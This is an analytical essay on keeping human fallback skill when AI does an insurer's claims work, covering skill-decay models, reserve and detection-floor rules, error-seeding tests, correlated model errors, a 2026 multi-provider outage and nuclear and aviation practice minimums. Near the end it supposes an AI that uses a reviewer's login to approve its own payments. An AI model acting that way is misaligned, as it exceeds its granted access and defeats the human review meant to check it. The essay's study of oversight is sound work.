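Many backups should be cut. Since 1999, ships have not had to carry a radio officer who could send distress calls in Morse code, a skill that had saved many lives. The replacement system combines satellites with automated radio, and it requires ships to have at least two independent ways of sending an alert to shore. Morse was no longer needed even as a backup, whereas most Loran users had stopped needing it for daily use but could still have used it as a backup.

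Caosun and Aral also argue that letting people's skills lapse is beneficial for some work, because AI alone produces more than a fully trained person could. They give data entry and standard letters as examples, and expect the list to grow as AI improves. The insurer's routine claims may already qualify. But their model doesn't include AI outages, so it shows only that people need not do this work while the AI is running.

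Years in which nothing went wrong are weak evidence that a fallback is unnecessary, though managers who want to cut one often cite them. If the annual risk in the opening example were 1 percent instead of 5, the fallback would avoid only 0.1 million dollars of loss a year and the insurer should drop it. The chance of ten years without a failure is 90 percent at the lower risk and 60 percent at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally plausible should, after ten such years, put the chance of the lower one at only 60 percent. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower risk would take more than 70 years without a failure.

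A good case for cutting therefore has to rest on a change that makes some interruption rarer or less harmful. For example, the insurer's payment system may now be able to run without the AI, or a new contract may guarantee an independent replacement within a day. The manager should be able to name the change and the interruption it affects, and explain why the replacement would not fail at the same time as the AI. Being 0.3 million over budget does not reduce the risk, just as California's deficit did not make a pandemic less likely.

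## How much fallback is worth keeping?

Besides keeping its fallback or cutting it, the insurer could keep a smaller one, but it would have to decide how small. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, by the economist Li Gan and by Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a method for deciding this. It deals with people who check work for errors, usually with the help of an automated checker and sometimes without it.

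Suppose some of the repair estimates that reach the insurer are inflated. A program scores each estimate, and a reviewer uses both the estimate and the score to decide whether to stop the payment. If the program goes down, the reviewer has to decide from the estimate alone. The insurer has to pay for the skill to do this all year, although the program does most of the detecting.

### Why skill is worth less next to a good checker

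Inflated estimates look more suspicious on average than honest ones, but some honest estimates look more suspicious than some inflated ones. The reviewer therefore needs a threshold of suspicion for stopping a payment. A lower threshold catches more inflated estimates but delays more honest customers. Gan and Gan set the threshold so that the *false-alarm rate*, the share of honest claims wrongly stopped, is 5 percent. The share of inflated estimates that reviewers catch then depends on how much evidence they have.

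The evidence comes from three sources, which add up: what anyone would notice without special training, what the reviewer's skill reveals, and what the checker contributes. In the model's units, the first source is worth 0.25, and the three checkers that Gan and Gan compare are worth 2.25, 6.25 and 16. If the total is E, reviewers catch the share

Φ(√E − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1, and 1.645 is the threshold that produces 5 percent false alarms.

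Take a reviewer who has 2 units of skill and could train to reach 3. The formula gives these results:

| Checker | Caught with 2 units of skill | Caught with 3 units | Extra catches per 1,000 inflated estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 99.6% | 99.7% | 1 |
| Weakest | 68.3% | 75.8% | 75 |
| Switched off | 44.2% | 56.3% | 120 |

Training people helps most when the checker is off. It adds almost nothing when the strongest checker is running, because that checker leaves hardly anything for them to catch. An insurer that buys the better checker therefore has less reason to train people, even if the new checker is off as often as the old one.

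*Managing the Human Fallback*, by contrast, found that a firm whose workers cannot leave has no reason to invest less in their skill when AI becomes more capable. Gan and Gan's reviewers add evidence even when the checker is working, and a better checker can replace that evidence.

Skill and the checker could make each other more valuable if the insurer allowed false alarms on fewer than about 2.3 percent of honest claims and the evidence was so weak that reviewers caught less than half the errors. Even with that limit on false alarms, Gan and Gan prove that improving a checker reduces investment in skill if the checker can already catch half the errors without skilled help.

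Some tools also need an expert to interpret their output, and a model that simply adds up evidence leaves this out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites economic research in which cheaper prediction raises the value of human judgment in some tasks and lowers it in others. If the insurer's program reported that a plumber had charged twice the local rate, someone would still have to judge whether the charge was reasonable.

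### What a cost-minimizing organization keeps

Gan and Gan simulated an organization that minimizes the combined long-run cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. It bears all the harm from missed errors and knows that skill fades. It loses 15 percent of its skill each period and can replace it by having people do some routine work by hand or by paying for separate training. The checker is down 20 percent of the time, and outages last about eight periods on average. The model doesn't fix the length of a period, which could be a week or a quarter.

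The table compares three such organizations after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Units of skill | Errors caught, checker working | Errors caught, start of interruption | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
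| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strongest checker has stopped routine practice and keeps only a little training, because the first few hours of training cost less than doing the work by hand. When the checker fails, the organization's staff miss 78.5 percent of errors, compared with the 87.4 percent that people with no special training would miss.

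In the previous section, managers let skill go because they would leave before the loss arrived or because the loss fell on somebody else. Neither reason applies here. Over a long simulated history, the organization with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, the one with the strongest checker does worse, missing 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. If an error does the same harm whenever it happens, letting the skill go was the right decision.

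The parameters are invented. A commercial claims program would probably be down much less than 20 percent of the time, which would strengthen the result, because a cost-minimizing firm has even less reason to maintain skill when interruptions are rarer.

The quick recovery is harder to accept. The simulated organization starts rebuilding at once, and its training takes effect in the next period. Two other theoretical models suggest that people may not go back to working unaided so readily. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), people delegate more whenever AI-assisted work appears to go better than their own. A more capable AI can then widen the range of starting points from which they end up with little skill. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy their more successful peers.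 A period of low AI prices can leave them dependent on AI even after prices return to their old level, because their own skill has faded in the meantime.

Gan and Gan's reviewers also use all the skill they have. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, describes another problem: motivating people to oversee an AI system gets harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable.

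### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

Many continuity plans call for retraining people if the AI fails. Gan and Gan's *reserve rule* specifies how much skill the organization must already have for such a plan to work.

Let K be the skill required to meet a detection target, and q the share of skill that survives from one period to the next. Training that begins when the checker fails first helps L periods later. Until then the organization has only its starting stock, S, which shrinks to Sq after one period, Sq² after two, and Sq^(L−1) in the last period before the training takes effect. That last amount must still be at least K, so

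S ≥ K / q^(L−1)

With q = 0.9 and L = 4, the divisor is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the organization must start with 1.372 times the requirement. If it started with exactly the requirement, it would fall to 90 percent of that level one period later, then 81 percent, then 73 percent. A team that could catch 90 percent of errors on the first day would catch about 81 percent by the fourth period. Even excellent trainees can't correct decisions the team made before they arrived.

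The margin grows quickly with slow training and fast forgetting. These are the multiples of K that the organization must hold at the start:

| Skill surviving each period | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 3.81 |

Training that has already started does count. Suppose q = 0.9, L = 4, and a class of trainees equal to 0.3 of the requirement will qualify two periods after the interruption begins. The starting stock then needs to be only 1.11 times the requirement.

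The same arithmetic applies to the insurer's weekly volume. To meet its three-week target, the insurer needs almost no margin, even if new assessors take months to train, because the team loses little of its existing skill in three weeks. But suppose the insurer stops trusting the AI and switches it off, with no date for switching it back on. New assessors take four months to train, and each month the team loses 10 percent of its capacity as tired people resign. To settle 150 claims a week until the new assessors are ready, the team must start with a capacity of 206 claims a week. It now has 125, or 155 if its newcomers have practiced.

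The rule assumes that people don't improve by doing the work during the interruption. The insurer's five veterans probably would improve. If they got back to their old speed of 40 claims a week each, they would handle 200 a week without new recruits. Gan and Gan accept that the requirement is smaller in such cases.

### The lowest cost or a guaranteed minimum

An organization that minimizes expected cost gives little weight to an unlikely interruption. It could instead adopt a *detection floor*, a rule that its staff must be able to catch a minimum share of errors whenever the checker fails, however rarely that happens.

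Gan and Gan calculated the cost of a 50 percent floor for organizations that all start with 2.5 units of skill. Without the floor, the cost per period is 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the strongest. The floor adds nothing to the first two figures, because those organizations would keep enough skill anyway. With the strongest checker, it adds 0.106, or about 15 percent. The resulting total of 0.807 is still a third lower than the total with the middle checker, so the cost of this floor is not a reason to avoid buying the stronger checker.

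A stricter floor, which requires catching 90 percent of errors without the checker, would take 8.31 units of skill, more than any of the three organizations has. By the model's cost formula, maintaining that much skill would cost about 1.7 per period, more than twice the entire cost of running the strongest checker without a floor.

With a floor, nobody has to estimate how often interruptions happen, which the insurer could take more than 70 quiet years to learn from its own record. The floor also holds up better if errors and interruptions come together. A botched software update, for example, might disable the checker and corrupt the estimates on the same day. An organization that had minimized its costs on the assumption that errors arrive at a steady rate would then have too little skill, whereas the floor applies to each error, however many there are. Someone still has to choose the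 floor's level, which depends on how much harm a missed error does.

An organization also keeps less skill when others bear part of the harm. With the middle checker, an organization that bears all the harm keeps 2.46 units of skill and catches 50 percent of errors at the start of an interruption. One that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps 0.57 units and catches 23 percent. Meeting the 50 percent floor would add 0.117 per period to the second organization's costs and nothing to the first's.

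The length of interruptions affects how much skill is worth, even when total downtime stays the same. If failures occurred at random in 20 percent of periods, interruptions would last 1.25 periods on average, and the first unit of skill with the middle checker would be worth 2.46 whether or not the checker was working. With interruptions of about eight periods, that unit is worth 4.38 once the checker has failed but only 1.98 while it works, because a failure in the next period is then unlikely. Long interruptions therefore give an organization a strong reason to build skill after the checker fails but a weaker one beforehand, when a slow training program would have to begin.

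### Accepting more false alarms

During an interruption the insurer could also lower its threshold and stop more payments. If it accepted false alarms on 20 percent of honest claims instead of 5 percent, the organization with the middle checker would catch 78.9 percent of errors instead of 50.0 percent with the same people. The one with the strongest checker would catch 50.6 percent instead of 21.5 percent, just enough to meet the floor without any extra training. The 90 percent floor would take 4.26 units of skill instead of 8.31 and would cost about two-thirds less to maintain.

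Stopping more inflated estimates would also delay more honest customers. Suppose 10 of the 150 estimates the insurer handles in a week are inflated. With the middle organization's skill, the insurer would stop 8 of them instead of 5, but it would wrongly delay 28 honest customers instead of 7. Its team, already short of time, would also have to recheck every stopped claim, and the model leaves out that extra work.

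### How to measure what people can do unaided

The insurer can use any of this only if it knows how well its reviewers detect inflated estimates without the program. Gan and Gan recommend testing them on new cases with known answers. If real errors are too rare, the insurer can plant some, which researchers call *seeding*. It must count false alarms as well as detected errors, since a reviewer who rejected every estimate would catch every error.

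A hospital experiment shows how much the setting of such a test matters. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers and raised false alarms on 20 percent of the clean images. When six of them later read all 100 in a single session, knowing that it was a study, they missed 12 percent of the cancers and raised false alarms on 27 percent of the clean images.

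The *sensitivity index*, d', combines the two rates into one measure of how well people tell good cases from bad:

d' = z(share of errors caught) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z is the inverse of Φ and converts a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve. In ordinary work the radiologists caught 70 percent, so d' = z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.37. In the test session d' was 1.79. Squaring d' gives the total evidence E in Gan and Gan's model, so E is 1.87 for ordinary work. Subtracting the score of people without special training leaves the part that comes from skill.

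With only 50 images of each kind, the difference between 1.37 and 1.79 may be chance. The radiologists' threshold probably explains much of the gap in missed cancers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in visual search experiments consistently demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, while their ability to tell targets from other things changes much less. An insurer that tests its team on claims of which half are fraudulent will therefore probably see a better catch rate than it would in a real outage. In experiments that the paper reviews, a short run of cases with many targets and immediate feedback lowered people's threshold for reporting them, and the change lasted into later runs where targets were rare.

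The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that matter. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of the errors planted in its ratings and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of the smallest errors and 55 percent of the largest. But they revised only 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, against 17 percent where it was right. The insurer should therefore count the payments its reviewers stop, because reviewers may notice a problem without acting on it.

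A low score doesn't prove that AI has eroded anyone's skill, either. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal planted nine major errors in reports of medical trials and invited 607 of its reviewers to take part. On average they found 2.6. To detect a decline, the insurer needs a score from before its reviewers began relying on the program.

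The insurer can test the program with the same cases. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. AccComp's accountants also failed to notice something missing, so the insurer should plant some claims with a missing document. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so nobody can calculate d' from these results.

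Testing people with and without the checker shows how much the checker adds. In Gan and Gan's middle organization, E is 2.71 without the checker and 8.96 with it. The difference, 6.25, is what the checker would score alone. If a real team gained less than that, its members might be deferring to the checker instead of adding their own judgment, or seeing the same evidence it uses. Retesting the checker on current work can also expose a silent failure before anyone reports a fault.

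### How large a test has to be

With 100 faulty cases and 100 clean ones, the middle organization's d' of 1.65 has a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 clean cases reduces the standard error to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and measuring them takes many clean cases.

A test with 100 cases of each kind is large enough to show that this organization falls far short of a 90 percent floor, which would require an E of 8.56 rather than its current 2.71. But the test is too small to detect the 0.37 units of skill that the organization would lose in one period without practice. Confirming that loss would require well over 3,000 cases of each kind in both the first and second tests, so it is more practical to wait until more skill has faded or to pool results across people.

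Even the smaller test would be slow at the insurer, whose team decides 20 claims a week from scratch. If one in ten of these were a planted faulty claim, the team would take about a year to get through 100 of them. A special session would be much faster, but as with the radiologists, it would probably make the team look better than it is.

The reserve rule also requires estimates of q and L. Gan and Gan suggest estimating q by repeating the test and recording how much each person practiced in between. Chance variation in the scores makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. To correct for this, they would score two halves of each test separately and use one half to allow for the noise in the other. The insurer can estimate L by looking up how long past trainees took to become competent. This estimate is cautious because trainees begin to help before they are fully competent.

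### The missing decay rates

How much fallback is worth keeping depends heavily on q, which nobody has measured in most jobs. If skill fades by 20 percent a year, as Catrinescu assumed, a four-month training delay calls for a starting margin of about 6 percent. If it fades by 10 percent a month, the margin is 37 percent. Both rates are assumptions. The colonoscopy results from Poland don't settle what the real rate is, and Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that the study now carries a published correction.

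Bauer also calculates a much larger fallback by a different method, using the formula from *Managing the Human Fallback* for the share of work that people must do to keep their skill steady. With an AI that fails 10 percent of the time, radiologists would have to stay engaged in 92 percent of the work, so a hospital that followed this advice would save very little by using AI. Software developers, whose AI fails 30 percent of the time, would have to stay engaged in 75 percent of the work.

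The formula still leaves out scheduled practice, which the organizations Gan and Gan describe can use at any time. Bauer's figures also imply that radiologists forget slightly faster than they learn. If they learned ten times as fast as they forgot, the formula would give 50 percent. Bauer chose the rates to fit published evidence rather than estimating them from radiologists' work.

Gan and Gan's method is narrower than its title suggests. It covers one type of error at a time, so reviewers who are good at spotting inflated estimates would need a separate test for forged identities. It measures accuracy but not speed, so the insurer would still have to count how many claims the reviewers handle each week. It also assumes that errors don't change when the organization is weaker, which would be wrong if dishonest builders heard that the checker was down and sent in their most inflated estimates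 that week.

Some work needs no human fallback. If an insurer can hold a large repair payment until its AI checker is working again, and waiting doesn't harm the customer, nobody needs to be able to judge the estimate without AI. But a family paying for a hotel room can't wait that long, so the insurer needs someone who can judge their claim without it.

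## Can a second AI system or a safe shutdown take the place of people?

The best argument against a human reserve is that another AI might do all of the first one's work, while even practiced people can do only a small part of it. Another company's AI could read the file on that family's claim and settle the claim within minutes, and it could also settle the rest of the week's 1,000 claims. The insurer's eight reviewers could handle 155 a week, and only if the insurer spent 1.8 salaries a year on practice and drills.

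### What could stand in for people

The insurer could sign up with a second supplier and connect its claims software to both. Suppliers usually charge by use, so an idle account costs little. Most of the cost is testing, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and someone has to rerun them on old claims whenever either model changes. With a tested connection, the switch could take minutes instead of the weeks the insurer might otherwise spend on contracts and trials. Some half-finished claims would still have to start again. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC says that firms can keep copies of their prompts and outputs but, as far as he knows, can't simply move the state of a conversation to another model.

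The insurer could also keep a copy of an *open-weight model*, one whose developer publishes the trained model for others to run. No supplier can switch that copy off. The insurer would have to pay for powerful servers all year or try to rent them in an emergency, when none might be available. It would also need staff who could run them. Switching to the copy takes minutes if the servers are already on.

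Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, though not by much. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag on other measures, at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber skills. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, although poor hosting of the open models may exaggerate the gap in private tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more optimistic and consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks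 behind Anthropic's growth.

A lag of four to eight months matters little if the insurer's AI was already settling claims well a year ago. The programmers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June kept up their output with an older model. The insurer would still have to test the open model on its own claims, since a general index doesn't cover them.

Older rule-based software is cheaper but more limited. AccComp's old accounting program showed how reliable it can be. A program could pay for a burst pipe whenever the policy is in force, the customer has sent a photo and the bill is under 2,000 dollars. The insurer could switch such a program on at once if somebody had kept its price lists current, but the program would have to set aside any claim its rules didn't cover.

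The insurer could also plan to stop deciding claims until the AI came back. It would tell customers when to expect a decision and send a fixed advance of, say, 2,000 dollars to everyone with an urgent claim. At 150 urgent claims a week, three weeks of advances would come to 900,000 dollars, most of which the insurer would owe anyway. If one customer in ten turned out not to be entitled and kept the money, the insurer would lose 90,000 dollars. With a 5 percent chance of such an interruption each year, the expected loss is 4,500 dollars a year, compared with 300,000 for the human fallback. Once the AI came back, it could clear the 3,000 waiting claims far faster than people could.

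I find this hard to argue with for a three-week outage. The advance pays for a hotel, but someone still has to decide whether the insurer will pay for a new roof. If the AI never comes back, the queue grows by 1,000 claims a week.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

A second supplier was a poor backup that morning. ITPro reports that Anthropic confirmed errors in several Claude models at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time. Grok, the chatbot from xAI, failed at about 6:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that an OpenAI routing error began at 7:43 and kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI put in a fix at 8:17, but more errors followed.

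Claude recovered by 9:16 and Grok by 10:05. OpenAI's incident ended at 9:15 according to ITPro, but at 9:55 according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). ChatGPT drew its most Downdetector complaints in more than a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Google's Gemini had narrower problems. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three companies to go down at once.

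A second supplier would have helped for part of the morning. A Claude customer who moved to OpenAI at 6:23 would have had 80 minutes of service before the backup began to fail too. All three services had problems at the same time for at least the 34 minutes of the routing error and at most about an hour and a half. Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher error rates rather than a complete failure, so some requests probably still went through. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, also had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude.

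Grok's failure fairly clearly came from an outage at the Memphis data center of SpaceX, whose AI division runs Grok. SpaceX reported the outage and apologized to the "compute partners" who rent capacity there. A Chinese news report, 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, attributes the outage to construction work that accidentally affected a power line. It also cites SpaceX as saying that the failure affected Anthropic and Google. People familiar with the company had told The Information that its first two data centers opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment usual at large cloud companies, so one fault could stop a whole cluster.

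Claude's failure probably had the same source. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a 340-megawatt SpaceX data center in Memphis. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month. But Anthropic blamed only an "infrastructure issue", and Engadget noted that the company had not said whether the Memphis data center was involved.

The idea that displaced users then overloaded OpenAI is conjecture, which ITPro traces to posts on X. The order of events fits, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, and it has had failures with other causes. On 23 July, it had almost seven hours of errors after an infrastructure provider's network maintenance went wrong (OpenAI, 2026). A surge might have triggered or worsened the routing error in September, but the press reports give no traffic figures to show this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no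 cloud failures that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. Xinhua found no confirmation that the three outages had a common cause.

### How one cause can take out the backup

Suppose two suppliers are each down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for less than an hour a year. Now suppose a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause that stops both. They are then down together for more than nine hours a year. Adding a third supplier that could be stopped by the same cause would reduce that by less than an hour.

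Two AI companies may depend on the same data center, network provider or power line. The insurer may also create a shared weak point if its staff log in to both systems through one identity service. Automatic defenses against attack can also disrupt service. In OpenAI's July outage, the provider's defenses set off a second wave of disruption after service had begun to recover. Customers can't easily work out their exposure from outside. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that when suppliers fail together without a clear cause, customers cannot judge how likely a repeat is.

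A government order can have the same effect. The US directive of June 2026 left other models available, but an order covering every model above a certain capability would stop the second supplier too. An open-weight copy would keep running on the insurer's servers, but the insurer would have to switch it off if the order also banned its use. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a US order against American suppliers might not cover them, while a trade dispute might affect only them. A simple rule-based program would probably not be affected in either case.

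### Different models, same mistakes

Models can also make the same mistakes when every server is running. Their developers train them on much the same public text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

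*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting instead. Across 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always rose and fell together. If three forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of

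3 / (1 + 2r)

independent forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they were more accurate, or when they shared a developer or a base architecture. An insurer that picks the strongest backup may therefore get one that makes similar mistakes to its main system. An older model from the same supplier would also be a poor check on a newer one.

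Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one plausible wrong option can lead otherwise dissimilar models to the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how often any two would agree on a wrong answer anyway. Exam and forecasting questions also differ from insurance claims, so the insurer can't tell from these studies how correlated its own systems' errors are. It could measure this by running both systems on old claims with known answers.

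If a backup model has the same flaws as the main system, switching to it during an outage leaves the insurer no worse off than before. Shared flaws become a problem when the insurer relies on one model to catch the other's errors.

### Which of the four events a second AI can cover

A second AI is usually enough to cover an outage, and often the insurer doesn't need one, because a three-hour failure like September's delays a claim by only three hours.

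A company can also manage the loss of an AI model if it has a substitute from a different supplier. In August 2026 OpenAI moved to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought the company. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* (2026) reports that Cursor responded by saying those models were a tiny part of its business. A firm with only one supplier could not have dismissed the loss so easily. An in-house copy of a model gives more protection against a supplier's decision, but not against a ban on using the model.

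Silent failures are harder to handle. A second AI can redo a sample of the first one's decisions and flag disagreements. This costs little and catches errors the two systems don't share, but if both read the same outdated price list, they will agree on the wrong figure. When they disagree, someone has to know enough about the work to tell which one is right.

But a second AI could be very good at repairing the damage. The insurer's team would need more than ten weeks to redo 1,300 misread water-damage claims, which a sound model might finish in a day. The five veterans could first test the model by deciding 60 of the claims themselves, which would take them about half a week at their present speed. If the model got all 60 right, the insurer could be about 95 percent confident that the model's error rate on such claims was below 5 percent. Testing the model seems to me a better use of scarce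 skill than trying to match the AI's volume, though it does require people who can still decide a claim correctly.

The case for a second AI is weakest when the first has been switched off to contain it. Suppose the insurer switches its system off for using a reviewer's login to approve its own payments. A new model with the same access could do the same. On the first day, the insurer wouldn't know whether the fault lay in that one model, in how its own staff had set up the permissions, or in something common to models trained in similar ways. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at Omdia, describes a related problem with backups in ITPro. Restoring the latest one after an attack that corrupts data can bring the corruption back, so a firm has to prove that the restored version is safe to run. Until the insurer knows what went wrong, it would be safer to use people and simple rules, or to stop.

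### Work that can wait and work that cannot

A claim for a stolen bicycle can wait a month with little harm. A family without a home can wait perhaps two days, or a few weeks if it gets an advance. Vermont's hospital could postpone some chemotherapy, but the delay put patients at risk. A pilot cannot suspend a flight halfway across an ocean, so whatever replaces a failed autopilot must already be on board.

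For each type of work, an organization can compare how long the work can safely wait with how long the substitute takes to start. An open-weight model that takes two weeks to set up is a good backup for bicycle claims but too slow to help the family. The comparison also depends on how long the event lasts. An outage normally ends within hours, but containment may have no end date, and a pause that was harmless in the first week can become the main source of harm by the sixth.

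### When a skill can go for good

The following conditions give an organization good grounds for abandoning a skill. One is enough, but some condition has to hold in each of the four events:

- **The work can stop safely.** The stop has to be tolerable for the longest interruption the organization plans for, including the time needed to clear the backlog.
- **An independent substitute exists.** It must not share a data center, login, legal risk or likely source of error with the system it replaces. The ships that gave up Morse code had one.
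- **The skill can be rebuilt in time.** Teachers and materials have to survive somewhere else, as they did for celestial navigation, and relearning has to take less time than the work can wait.

The insurer can let most of its skill in routine claims lapse, because bicycle claims can wait and rules or a second AI can handle the simple ones. Urgent water-damage claims fail all three tests in a long containment, because families can't wait months, a second AI may have the same fault, and new assessors take four months to train. The insurer should also keep some people who can judge routine claims well enough to test a new system, even if they could never handle the volume. Without them, it could still buy a substitute, but it would have to rely on the seller or another AI to check the substitute's decisions.

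## Which ways of keeping people ready work, and how are they tested?

The insurer's minimum of ten practice claims a month is an invented figure, but nuclear plants and airlines have worked under minimum practice requirements for decades.

### Practice floors that already have legal force

To keep a license active, an operator at an American power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. A licensed engineer who has moved to a desk job can therefore stay qualified by spending 56 or 60 hours a quarter in the control room, about a week and a half of full-time work. Anyone who misses the minimum must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to licensed duties. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* subpart, which contains these conditions, requires only four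 hours a quarter at reactors that don't produce power.

Most shifts are uneventful, so hours on duty alone would not prepare operators for an emergency. The regulations also list 27 operations and malfunctions for operators to practice. They practice 12 of these every year, including shutting the reactor down, losing coolant and losing electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, including a fault in an automatic control system. Operators can practice on a simulator if it closely reproduces their own plant. A plant may design a different program if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it. Each operator also takes an operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. If an operator fails, the commission can keep them off duty until they have had more training.

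The airline rule is simpler. A pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, though those made in a good enough simulator count. A pilot who lapses has to make three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section does not specify how much of a flight the pilot must fly by hand, so a pilot could comply while using the autopilot from soon after every takeoff until shortly before landing.

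Neither rule specifies the level of skill its minimum is meant to secure. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* argues that a minimum should be based on how well an organization needs its people to perform unaided and how long help would take to arrive. It is also hard to tell how well the existing minimums work, because they apply to everyone in the trade and there is no comparable American group without them. The best evidence for them is only a correlation between recent practice and performance among airline pilots.

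The reactor rules show why a floor should specify the kind of work as well as the amount. The insurer's five veterans already decide about 17 claims a month each without AI, well above the floor, and they are still slower than they used to be. But these are the claims the AI system leaves to people, and they may include very few burst pipes. The insurer could follow the nuclear example and list the types of urgent claim everyone has to settle by hand at least once a year.

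### What happened when the regulator only gave advice

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, noticed in its flight data that manual handling errors had increased. In January 2013 it published *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety alert with no legal force. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to stress manual flying in training.

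Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, or whether they had done so more often since the alert. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but nobody had analyzed industry-wide data to check.

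The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two had analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, which resembled the FAA's own advice, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programs specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying. A pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake while being graded.

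Asking the pilots how often they flew by hand would not have filled the gap. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots by the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit group. Four in five reported that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they flew maneuvers with only the basic instruments that would remain after an automation failure, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs, on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. In daily flying, a pilot can fly by hand while following a *flight director*, a display that shows where to steer, so some of the pilots may have had plenty of practice at flying by hand but little at flying without guidance. The insurer's reviewers could have the same problem if they decided practice claims themselves but left the AI system's risk score on the screen.

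The FAA responded to the audit by citing a rule it had issued in late 2013, which added manual departures, arrivals and stall recovery to simulator training. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The auditors kept their recommendation open because the agency had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that the FAA issued another alert in May 2017 asking airlines to encourage manual flying.

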